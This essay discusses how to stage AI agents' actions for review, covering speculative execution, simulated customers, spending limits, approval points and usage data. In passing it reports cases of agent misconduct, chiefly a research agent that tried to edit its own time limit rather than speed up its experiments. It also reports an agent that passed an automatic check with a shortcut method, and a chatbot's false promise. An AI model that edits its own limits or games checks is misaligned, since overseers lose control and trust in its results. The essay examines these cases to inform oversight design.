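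The "customers" in both studies were language models following a script, and real people may be harder to predict. In Li and colleagues' test, the guesses with memory were right 21.2% of the time in conversations the agent eventually handled correctly, and 17.0% of the time in those where it failed. There were only 42 failures, but the lower accuracy in them is a problem for staging, because they are the conversations a reviewer would most want to catch.

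### Why staging can't use these guesses

All these systems save time because the real reply still arrives and shows whether a guess was wrong. Li and colleagues estimate that guessing is worthwhile whenever more than about 5% of guesses are right, since a wrong one wastes only a little computing. A staged batch has no such check, so at a 5% hit rate, 95% of the guesses would be wrong and would stay in the plan.

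In the case of the agent that asked a lift engineer which day suits her, a system that works ahead would send the email immediately, guess that she will say "Tuesday", and look up parking for that day. If she answers "Thursday", the system discards the lookup and loses nothing. A staging runtime would hold the email, so no answer would arrive to correct the guess.

Errors also build up when one guess follows another. In the AOSPEC data, predicted actions were entirely right 20.9% of the time for one step, 2.4% for three and 1.2% for five, so a staged plan that relied on five such guesses would almost always contain an error.

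Systems that work ahead also limit which actions they start early. Ye and colleagues rule out guesses that would delete records or place orders unless the system can reverse the effects, and Li and colleagues allow only a fixed list of read-only actions. If either system correctly guessed that a customer would agree to an exchange, it could fetch her order sooner, but it would not submit the exchange until she agreed.

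### Holding changes while lookups run live

*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SpecAgent. A small model drafts the agent's next few steps, running lookups along the way and using the live replies to plan. It stops at the first action that would change something, because every later step would depend on the outcome. A large model then reviews the draft, accepts the steps before the first mistake, and corrects that mistake.

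On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, SpecAgent succeeded 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the large model alone and 80.4% for the small model alone. It took 54% as long as the large model alone and called that model 3.1 times per conversation instead of 13.1. SpecAgent stages actions in very small batches, which works well here because the small model never has to plan beyond a held action.

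Wang and colleagues also tried holding the agent's messages to the customer for review. This more than tripled the calls to the large model, made conversations at least 2.5 times as long, and lowered the success rate. The extra reviews made the system slower than using the large model throughout, even though the reviewer was a program. But without this review, SpecAgent has no protection against a false promise like the one Air Canada's chatbot made.

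Speculative Actions is meant to leave the agent's results unchanged. In the same study, the team adapted the method's published code to these retail tasks. The success rate was only 48.5%, and the runs took longer than with the large model alone. The problem may be in the code rather than the idea, but a developer should measure whether guessing changes the results.

### Rehearsing with simulated people and websites

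A developer can also use predicted replies before the real task begins by letting the agent practise on simulated customers or a practice website. Some of what the agent does in rehearsal won't work in the real task. In the web-browsing tests by Li and colleagues, the agent picks buttons and links by number, and these numbers can change each time a page loads. If a reviewer approved "click item 12" after a rehearsal, the agent might press a different button on the live site, so she should approve the purpose of the click, such as adding a particular pair of shoes to the basket. A practice site may also lack the defences against automated visitors that stopped some agents in the ClawBench tests.

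Simulated customers are harder to check than practice websites because people vary so much. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares τ-bench's simulated customer with real people, keeping the tasks, the agent and the scoring the same. A systematic difference in the results should therefore come from the customers. Faults in the benchmark's tasks affect both sides of the comparison.

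The study also measures how closely simulated customers behave like real ones, using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If one list has ten items, another has eight, and they share six, the coefficient is 2 × 6 / (10 + 8), or 0.67. After each conversation, customers give their opinion of the agent in a survey. These measures can give different results. A simulated customer might lead the agent to the correct refund while writing messages no shopper would write, or give good marks to an agent that real people find irritating.

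*Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also uses τ-bench, concludes in its subtitle that simulated users are "unreliable proxies for human users". This is a reason to be cautious about customer support scores from such tests, including SpecAgent's. The scores measure how an agent handles a scripted language model, and its success rate with real customers could be higher or lower.

Rehearsal is still a quick way to learn how an agent typically behaves. Suppose the office manager's agent practises on 300 simulated lift engineers. If it books the wrong day in 12 runs, its error rate is 4%, give or take about two percentage points. If it makes no mistakes, the calculation used for TomasuLLM puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A developer could find out in an afternoon that the agent treats "Thursday might be tricky" as a yes, and correct this before the agent contacts a real engineer.

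These margins apply only to engineers like the simulated ones. If real engineers sometimes reply "either day, but not before the school run" and the simulated ones never do, another 3,000 rehearsals won't show how the agent handles that reply. Comparing a sample of rehearsals with real conversations would help find such gaps.

An agent can't learn from rehearsal what this engineer will say. The same bike sold at different prices in Anthropic's parallel markets, even though the people and goods were the same. Suppose a perfect simulator showed that 60% of engineers in her position choose Tuesday and 40% choose Thursday. An agent that had to book before hearing from her should choose Tuesday, but it would still be wrong 40% of the time.

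## What the cases share and what can be approved beforehand

Negotiation, customer support, web purchases, trading and laboratory work all include steps that an agent can't choose well until it gets an outside reply. Software work has just as many such steps, but a copy of the code can supply most of the replies. Most figures in this table come from single examples, such as one bike sale or one exchange request, so they indicate a rough scale rather than an average.

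| Case | Who or what replies | Can a copy reply instead? | Rounds in one task | How long the other side will wait | What a bad probe costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | A buyer or seller, or their agent | No | Three messages for a second-hand bike | Until a better offer comes along | A revealed limit, or a promise the owner has to keep |
| Customer support | The customer | Only for the shop's records | Seven messages in a chat, three by email | Minutes in a chat, days by email | A false statement the customer acts on (C$650.88 for Air Canada) |
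| Web purchases | A website | Rarely, but most pages respond without selling anything | Many pages, often one commit | Until a hold or session expires | A cancellation fee, or a whole non-refundable fare |
| Trading | Other traders | Only for orders too small to move the price | A small order and a larger one, repeated all day | Seconds or less for fast traders | About $7,150 a day for each of eight fast traders |
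| Laboratory work | A physical or chemical process | No | Six in Ginkgo's experiment | Indefinitely, unless samples spoil | About $10 of reaction mix per plate, or a sample nobody can replace |
| Software | Tests, builds and error messages | Yes, except for real users and outside services | Often hundreds, all on the copy | Indefinitely | Seconds of computing time |

### Replies that depend on the agent's conduct

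In bargaining and trading, an agent's attempt to learn something can change the answer. A seller who reads that a buyer has "up to $100" may well raise her price, and traders who notice a large order may withdraw their offers. The yield of a protein recipe, by contrast, doesn't depend on how eager the agent seems.

This affects how much harm a pause for review does. In a laboratory, a pause does little except delay the work. In a negotiation, the other side notices the pause and may read something into it. A buyer who takes a day to answer every offer looks less keen, which could help, but the seller also has a day to find someone else. In a fast market, the price has moved by the time the reviewer finishes reading.

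Customers rarely bluff, but they act on what the agent tells them, so a wrong answer can do harm before any record changes. Buying on a website is easier to handle because often only one click commits the buyer.

A runtime can undo almost all of a failed attempt on a software copy if it has recorded everything the attempt changed. Chen and colleagues had Cordon undo a bad step in 15 scripted trials. It took a median of about four milliseconds, and the task could continue in all 15. The ordinary restore command in Git, a common tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the task could not continue in any trial. But if an agent reveals a budget to a seller, no runtime can undo what the seller has learned.

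### Four things a reviewer can approve

If the whole batch of actions can't be prepared before the agent acts, a reviewer can still approve the next round, the last irreversible step, limits set in advance, or a rule for responding to replies.

To approve the next round, she reads every action the agent can settle with the replies it already has. She sees the exact content, such as 78 recipes with their volumes or one email with all its questions. She does not see the later rounds, so a series of reasonable steps could lead somewhere she would have refused to go at the start. This approach suits laboratories and email support, and it need not take many approvals, because a few well-sized rounds can capture most of the benefit of feedback. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend a similar unit for Atomix, in which a transaction normally covers one phase of the agent's work rather than a single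 call or an entire long task.

Approving the last irreversible step means letting the agent work live up to that point, then checking the step before the agent takes it. For a flight, the reviewer sees the date, the passenger's name and the full price. She doesn't see any cheaper flight the agent overlooked, or what it told the airline's chat assistant. This kind of approval suits most web purchases, the acceptance that closes a negotiation, and the release of finished software, but not a live support chat, where any message may be irreversible.

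When limits are set in advance, the reviewer sees a few numbers and lists, such as a maximum price, permitted sellers and a deadline, but none of the actions. Brokers' checks on orders work this way, as do the payment mandates a shopper signs before leaving an agent to buy tickets. Limits suit work that is too fast or too frequent for a person to follow.

The agent must not be able to change its own limits. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a test of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A spending limit should therefore be set in the runtime or at the bank, not in a file the agent can edit.

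A rule for responding specifies what the agent should do after each kind of reply, whereas a limit only prohibits certain actions. The reviewer might read "offer the bike at $50, sell to the first person who agrees, and never lower the price". She can't see the replies beforehand, or how the model will classify an ambiguous one, but she can reduce that uncertainty by trying the rule on 50 old replies and reading the results. Rules work well for firm-price sales, repeated telephone calls and failed laboratory plates. They work badly for open-ended bargaining, because five possible replies at each of six turns give 15,625 paths.

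Many tasks need a combination of rules, limits and stopping points. An agent booking a hotel could follow a rule for choosing dates, stay under a price limit while it compares rooms, and stop before it confirms the booking.

### Three suppliers and one contract

Suppose a food company needs one packaging machine, and its purchasing agent is bargaining with three suppliers, A, B and C. The owner has approved a limit of €20,000 per contract, and the runtime checks the price in every offer. The agent sends each supplier a binding offer of €20,000, so the company has a contract as soon as a supplier accepts. Each offer passes the check. If all three suppliers accept, the company owes

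3 × €20,000 = €60,000

for one machine it needs and two it doesn't.

*Parallelism or Concession* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) analyses purchases of this kind and distinguishes a limit on the price an agent may agree with any seller from a limit of one final deal. The food company's owner set only a price limit.

The risk depends on how often suppliers accept. Suppose each supplier's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anything from €16,000 to €24,000, and the three prices are independent. Each supplier then accepts €20,000 half the time. With m suppliers and a chance q that each accepts, Xu and Zhu's formula for the average number of surplus acceptances is

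m × q − [1 − (1 − q)^m]

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one supplier accepts. Here it is 87.5%, so the average is 1.5 − 0.875 = 0.625 surplus contracts. The company has at least one surplus contract half the time.

Even if the company can cancel, the offer to C may not be worth making. Suppose the machine is worth €26,000 to the company and cancelling a surplus contract costs €2,000. A contract at €20,000 then gains the company €6,000.

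- C's acceptance helps if A and B have both refused. The chance of this is 1/8, so the average gain is €750.
- C's acceptance is surplus if A or B has also accepted. The chance of this is 3/8, so the average cost is €750.

The two amounts cancel out. The offer to B is still worthwhile because, by the same method, it adds €1,000 on average compared with making an offer only to A.

If the suppliers' prices move together, making binding offers to all three is even worse. In the extreme case, all three accept or all three refuse, so approaching three gives the company no better chance of getting a machine than approaching one, and half the time it leaves the company with two surplus contracts.

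#### Marking the offers as non-binding

The agent could tell all three suppliers that the company will compare their answers and then sign one contract. If the runtime permits only one signature, the company can again owe at most €20,000. The agent still hears from everyone at once, but a supplier has less reason to offer a good price to a buyer that might not sign.

Evidence for this comes from Mercari, a Japanese marketplace for second-hand goods, where buyers in 2020 and 2021 haggled in public comments and could back out after agreeing a price. Kuno (2026), in *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining*, found that sellers were more likely to accept offers from buyers who promised to pay immediately, and that those buyers backed out less often. These buyers chose to make the promise, so part of the difference may be because they were keener to buy. Machine suppliers may also behave differently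 from people selling second-hand goods.

In Kuno's model, a seller demands a higher price from a buyer who keeps searching, to make up for the delay and the risk of losing the sale. In a simplified example, a supplier spends €500 to reserve a machine while it waits for the food company to sign. With a binding offer, each sale has to cover one reservation. If the supplier expects only half of its non-binding offers to end in a contract, each sale has to cover two, so the supplier's lowest price rises by €500. At €20,000, the chance that a given supplier agrees falls from 50% to about 44%, and the chance that at least one agrees falls from 87.5% to 82%.

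Non-binding offers also benefit the buyer, who can take a better deal if one appears. When Kuno simulated a market in which buyers could not search while bargaining, sellers gained on average and buyers lost.

#### Making one binding offer at a time

Alternatively, the agent could make a binding offer to A, wait for a refusal, and only then approach B. The company again risks no more than €20,000. Each offer needs an expiry date, because if A doesn't answer and the agent moves on to B while the first offer is still open, the company has €40,000 at risk.

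If every supplier takes two days to answer, the agent needs 3.5 days on average and six at most. The chance of a contract is still 87.5% if the company can wait that long. If it needs an answer within two days, the agent can ask only one supplier, and the chance falls to 50%. To reach 87.5% with one supplier, the agent would have to offer €23,000, which is over the limit.

Losing time can therefore weaken the agent's bargaining position. By making binding offers to three suppliers at once, the agent could have had the same 50% chance at about €17,650. Xu and Zhu prove a general version for a buyer with a single deadline. Under certain conditions on the spread of sellers' prices, the best price cap stays the same or falls as the buyer negotiates with more sellers at once.

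| Offers of €20,000 | Most the company could owe | Chance that someone accepts | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three binding offers at once | €60,000 | 87.5% | 2 days |
| Three non-binding offers at once | €20,000 | 82% | 2 days, plus signing |
| Binding offers one at a time | €20,000 | 87.5% | 6 days |
| One binding offer, with a two-day deadline | €20,000 | 50% | 2 days |

A compromise is an offer that binds only the supplier for a fixed period. *New Mechanism for Multiagent Extensible Negotiations* (2014) describes a scheme in which a supplier pays a penalty for withdrawing during this period but a buyer does not. The food company could collect three such offers and let two lapse. The suppliers carry the risk, so they may charge for it.

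The owner could also have approved a second limit of €20,000 on the total of all open binding offers. The runtime would set aside the full amount when the agent made an offer to A, and release it when A refused or the offer expired. This check wouldn't catch a carelessly worded non-binding offer, so the runtime should add a standard sentence to every non-binding offer saying that the company isn't bound until it signs. Xu and Zhu's model also allows for some surplus acceptances despite the rule of one final deal, because acceptances can arrive at almost the same time.

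### What a spending limit leaves open

The purchasing agent could stay within every limit on money and still cause trouble in ways that don't affect the price in the offer. It might promise supplier A a larger order next year, show B a price that A gave in confidence, or threaten C with a bad review.

In Anthropic's employee marketplace, a participant named Mikaela let her agent buy itself one gift for under $5. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, but in the same message it told the seller about the $5 limit. A check on the price alone would have approved that message.

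Some of this is easy to prevent. The runtime, rather than the agent, can write the sentence containing the price, and it can hold any message in which the agent mentions another amount. It can also block the names of other bidders and allow only delivery dates that the owner has confirmed. Promises are harder to detect, because "we'd love to work with you again" could be politeness or a hint at future orders. Rules for tone are even harder to write, and a person who reads a sample of messages may notice rudeness that a list of forbidden words would miss.

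### Approving limits or approving actions

Limits and rules set in advance let an agent act without anyone reviewing each action first. Passi and Singh, who studied a computational biology laboratory, argue that these controls are not enough for effective oversight. Sparse instructions leave too much to the agent's discretion, while exhaustive ones take so much work to write that they defeat the purpose of delegating.

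In one case, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly, whose speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check. Only people who examined the method discovered the mistake. A limit on the answer would not have caught it, and neither would a reviewer who approved only the final number.

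That is a good reason to inspect how an agent works, but a weaker reason to approve every action beforehand. The researchers found the fault after the run and could repeat the analysis because they still had the data.

The opposing view comes mainly from companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving steps to watching the work.

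In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article from the coding company Cursor, Gomes and McPeak add that people stop reading carefully after enough requests for permission. If so, someone can approve an action without having reviewed it.

The Claude Code figures show what users did but don't measure whether they caught more mistakes. Experienced users may also have interrupted more because they set harder tasks. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, and that other fields may differ. Interrupting an agent is useful in software because the user can usually discard the work. It helps much less after a seller's agent has promised the bike to someone.

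The two sides are closer than they first appear, since neither asks people to approve every step. Passi and Singh agree that agents lose much of their value if people have to review every action. In one case, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a single geography question, and reading all 7,230 words would take about half an hour at 240 words a minute. Passi and Singh want carefully chosen points at which people can inspect or stop the work, while Anthropic wants people to be able to monitor and intervene.

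Trading is the clearest case against approving each action, since a person can't read thousands of orders a day. It also shows the risk of relying on people to step in. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes while its staff were watching the live system. At this speed, software has to apply the limits and rules itself.

Limits can miss mistakes in support chats. A cap on refunds would not have stopped Air Canada's chatbot from giving the wrong deadline, and interrupting the chat after the customer had read the message would have been too late. But a program can check each message before it goes out, so a company can review actions individually without asking a person to approve each one.

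In laboratories, the most useful review falls between the two positions, with a person checking a summary of each plate instead of every recipe. Web purchases leave little to dispute because the last click is often the only action that commits the buyer, and a single approval there covers it.

Negotiation is the hardest case to settle. Approving every message would have meant about 16 approvals per person in the employee marketplace, but someone reading just the opening post would have stopped Rowan's agent from announcing its whole budget. An owner can therefore review some steps of a task and leave others to the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that even a capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, so the amount of autonomy is a design choice. The food company could read the first message to each supplier, let the agent haggle within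 its limits, and leave the signing to a person.

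## How much agent work depends on live replies

A company considering whether to stage its agents' actions needs to know how often the agents could finish a task before any action takes effect. Several large studies show what people ask agents to do, but none measures how often the agent needed a live reply. The widely quoted figure that only 0.8% of agent actions appear irreversible doesn't measure this either.

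### What people use agents for

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made in late 2025 and early 2026 through its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. Nearly 50% were for software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most.

In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) classified every request that a sample of 100,000 users made between July and October 2025 to the agent built into Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. The agent can send emails, book flights and buy things. Productivity, which includes editing documents and managing email, made up 36% of requests, followed by learning (21%), media (16%) and shopping (10%). Personal use accounted for 55% of all requests.

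The shopping figure also covers comparing products and looking for discounts, so it doesn't show how often the agent bought anything. Subtracting product searches, which were part of 6% of all requests, would not give the number of purchases, because one request can include both a search and a purchase.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked 177,436 published tools that use the Model Context Protocol. Software tools made up 67% of the total and 90% of downloads. The download counts come from two package libraries for programmers, so they probably overstate software's share, and they don't show whether an agent ever called a tool.

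The newest of these counts covers office work. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) reports on 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with Cowork, an agent for people who don't write code. Of these sessions, 33.4% were for business operations, such as combining scattered updates into one report or reconciling spreadsheets, and another 16.4% were for writing drafts, slides and proposals.

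| Study | What it counts | Software | Work that often involves outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public API | Tool calls | Nearly 50% | Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, a few percent each at most |
| Yang and colleagues, Comet | Requests | Part of the 36% for productivity | Shopping 10% |
| Stein, published tools | Downloads | 90% | Part of the remaining 10% |
| Anthropic, Cowork | Sessions | 8.7% | Sales 4%, customer support 0.8% |

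Software's share varies so much partly because the products differ. Developers who want code written mostly use Claude Code rather than Cowork. The unit of counting also matters. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) shows this with data on Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In June 2026, 17.3% of the people who used OpenAI's products through an organization had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but Codex produced 63.3% of the text that the models generated for this group. A small number of heavy users can account for most of the words or tool calls while barely affecting a count of people.

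### What the 0.8% figure leaves out

Anthropic had Claude judge each call in a sample of tool calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. But a support agent in a live chat normally writes its messages as ordinary text, without using a tool, so a sample of tool calls omits them.

When the agent handled Yusuf Rossi's exchange request in τ-bench, half of its 14 steps were messages that had to reach him live. A sample of tool calls would include none of those messages, and it would also miss a false promise like the one Air Canada's chatbot made.

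Even with the messages included, a count of irreversible actions would not measure how many steps depend on a reply, because a closing email is irreversible but needs no reply.

The sample also can't show what the agent did with a reply. Claude could see the conversation that came before each call, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session. If an agent emailed an engineer to ask about a date, the sample might contain the email but not the booking that depended on her answer.

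When the share is this low, small classifier errors can distort it a lot. If Claude wrongly labelled one reversible call in 200 as irreversible, those mistakes alone would make up about 0.5% of all calls, more than half of the reported figure. Missed irreversible calls would make the figure too low. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons its staff could not read the calls. The sample also mixes real work with tests, and Anthropic can't tell whether the trades in it were executed.

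### From calls to tasks

A reviewer who uses staging approves a whole task, so the share of tasks with an irreversible action is more useful than the share of calls. If every call independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a task of n calls contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.008)ⁿ

By this calculation, an action that makes up a very small share of calls could still occur in 21% of 30-call tasks and 55% of 100-call tasks.

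Both lengths are realistic. The median coding session in Microsoft 365 has 10 tool calls, according to *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026). For *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran agents on five benchmarks and found that most set-ups averaged between 12 and 62 turns per task. A turn can include several tool calls.

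Tasks are also getting bigger. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long each request to Codex would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

The calculation's weak point is the assumption of independence, because irreversible calls tend to cluster. An agent that emails 20 sales prospects makes 20 irreversible calls in one task, while an agent that tidies a spreadsheet makes none. If k is the average number of irreversible calls in the tasks that contain any, the share of tasks affected is

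n × 0.008 / k

For example, 1,000 tasks of 30 calls each contain 30,000 calls, of which 240 are irreversible. If those are grouped five to a task, only 48 tasks, or 4.8%, contain any.

| Calls per task | Irreversible calls come five to a task | Irreversible calls fall at random | No task has more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% | 8% |
| 30 | 4.8% | 21% | 24% |
| 100 | 16% | 55% | 80% |

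The last column shows that the true share could also be higher than the random one. Many web purchases follow this pattern, because only the last click commits the buyer.

A second complication is that tasks differ in length. Suppose a company's agents do ten coding tasks of 100 calls each and 100 errands of ten calls each. Half of the 2,000 calls are for coding, but 91% of the tasks are errands. If 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, there are 16 of them. If 16 errands each end with one, about 15% of all tasks are affected. If the 16 calls are instead emails sent by two errands, eight each, fewer than 2% of tasks are affected. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents work with many calls in a row, such as repeated edits to files.

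Some very long runs add calls without adding outside effects. The longest run that Yuan and colleagues recorded had 786 turns and came from a set-up in which a model kept retrying file edits, about 95% of which failed. Assuming one call per turn, the independence formula would give that run a 99.8% chance of an irreversible action, but failed edits change nothing.

### Interactive work that agents rarely do

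Software work is the easiest to stage because a copy of the code can supply most of the replies. If the mix of work people give agents becomes more like that of the whole economy, more tasks will involve someone outside the agent's system.

Developers seldom test agents on such work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to a US government database of 1,016 occupations. The benchmarks concentrate on computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The study also found that the skills the benchmarks test are mainly finding information and using computers, and that dealing with other people is largely absent.

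The likely reason is that benchmark designers prefer tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. A negotiation has neither a fixed course nor a single correct result. But the study probably overstates the gap for customer support, because its 43 benchmarks don't include τ-bench or its successors.

Low benchmark coverage doesn't prove low use, but usage data suggest a similar gap in management. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic (2026) found that 23% were managers, while management tasks were only 4% of Claude sessions. Many respondents listed judgment and management among the abilities AI lacks. People may therefore be doing some of the most interactive parts of their jobs themselves, which would make today's agent work look easier to stage than the jobs it comes from.

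A task's job category is a poor guide to whether it needs live replies. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that management tasks rose from 3% to 5% of traffic on Claude's consumer website. The increase came partly from work such as investment memos, which an agent could finish before anyone outside saw them, and partly from answering customers' questions, where the next message may depend on the customer's reply.

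There are some signs that agents are moving towards work with outside effects:

- The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and growth was fastest among people who aren't developers, according to Johnston and colleagues.
- Sales outreach and automated trading both at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months, Anthropic found.
- The share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, while use shifted towards running and deploying code, analysing data and writing documents, according to a separate Anthropic study.
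- Tools that change something, rather than only reading or analysing it, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026 in Stein's data.

None of these trends directly measures live replies. The sales category includes drafting emails, and the trading category includes watching prices and suggesting investments, all of which an agent can do without committing anything. Editing a local file counts as a change in Stein's data. The same browser tool can scroll down a page or buy a ticket, so a tool's name often doesn't show what the agent used it for.

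Some evidence also suggests that agent use isn't simply moving from code to conversation. About half of the Cowork sessions were for business operations and writing, much of which a reviewer could check as a finished document. Comet's users shifted over time from travel requests towards productivity, learning and careers. Today's mix of agent tasks probably overstates how much work across the economy could be staged, because so much of it is software, but these studies can't show by how much.

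### How to measure reply dependence

A direct study would need a sample of complete tasks, including the agent's chat messages as well as its tool calls. For each action, the researchers would answer three questions:

1. Does the effect leave the agent's system?
2. Does a later action use the reply?
3. Could a copy have given the same reply?

An action prevents the agent from staging the whole task only if the answers are yes, yes and no.

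| Action | Leaves the system? | Later action uses the reply? | Could a copy reply? | Can the whole task still be staged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests on a copy of a shop's code | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Submitting an exchange to the shop's order system | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the copy has the order and its rules | Yes |
| Sending an email that confirms a finished booking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
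| Asking a lift engineer which day suits her | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A fourth label could record whether the agent can cancel the action and at what cost. This would distinguish the question to the engineer from a seat hold, which can be cancelled.

An estimate of how much agent work depends on live replies should leave out questions to the agent's owner, because staging doesn't hold those back. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the agent stopped most often to let the user choose between approaches (35% of stops). The owner can answer such a question while every action with outside effects is still in the queue.

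The second question is the hardest to answer from a log, because an agent may use a reply that it didn't need. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt. The number of exchanges in a log therefore depends on which product was used as well as on the work.

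The researchers could test whether a reply mattered by rerunning the agent from the same point with a different reply. Suppose the engineer originally answered "Tuesday". They could run the agent 20 times with that answer and 20 times with "Thursday", in a sandbox that records its next action without carrying it out. If the agent books Tuesday in 19 of the first 20 runs and only one of the other 20, the booking depends on her reply. If it instead writes the same note to the office manager in nearly all 40 runs, the note does not depend on her reply. They need to repeat the original reply because a model can act differently from run to run even when nothing has changed.

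The reruns would show what the agent does, which may differ from what it should do. For example, an agent might book Tuesday whatever the engineer says, even though the right booking depends on the reply. People would have to check some of the tasks to catch such cases.

For each task, the study should also report the longest chain of replies in which each question depends on the previous answer. An agent that asks ten suppliers for a price at the same time needs two batches, one for the questions and one for the order. An agent that has to ask ten questions in succession needs 11 batches, so staging is practical only for the first task, although both involve ten live replies.

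A simple random sample would contain too few of the most relevant tasks. Customer support made up 0.8% of Cowork sessions, so 2,000 random sessions would include only about 16 support sessions. It would be better to take 300 tasks from each type of work and weight the results by how common each type is. If 20% of the 300 tasks in one type needed a live reply that no copy could give, the margin of error would be between four and five percentage points.

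The data also have to link the calls in a task and include their contents. The Microsoft records that Arya and colleagues used link most calls into sessions but leave out what people asked and what the system answered. Anthropic's API sample includes the contents but doesn't link the calls. Anthropic can follow complete sessions in Claude Code, but those are mostly software work, so Cowork would be a better place to start.

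Outside researchers might be able to run such a study. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three research institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage with its privacy-preserving analysis tool. The reruns would need more access than a usage summary provides, because the researchers would have to restore each task to the moment before the reply. One company's logs would also miss work that its customers have never given to an agent, such as a negotiation that a firm still leaves to its staff.

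An easier first step would be to have Claude judge, for each sampled API call, whether the agent chose it because of a reply to an earlier outside action, and whether a copy could have supplied that reply. Claude already has access to the conversation that led up to each call. Anthropic could publish the resulting share of calls that depend on live replies alongside the 0.8%, though it would still give too much weight to long tasks.
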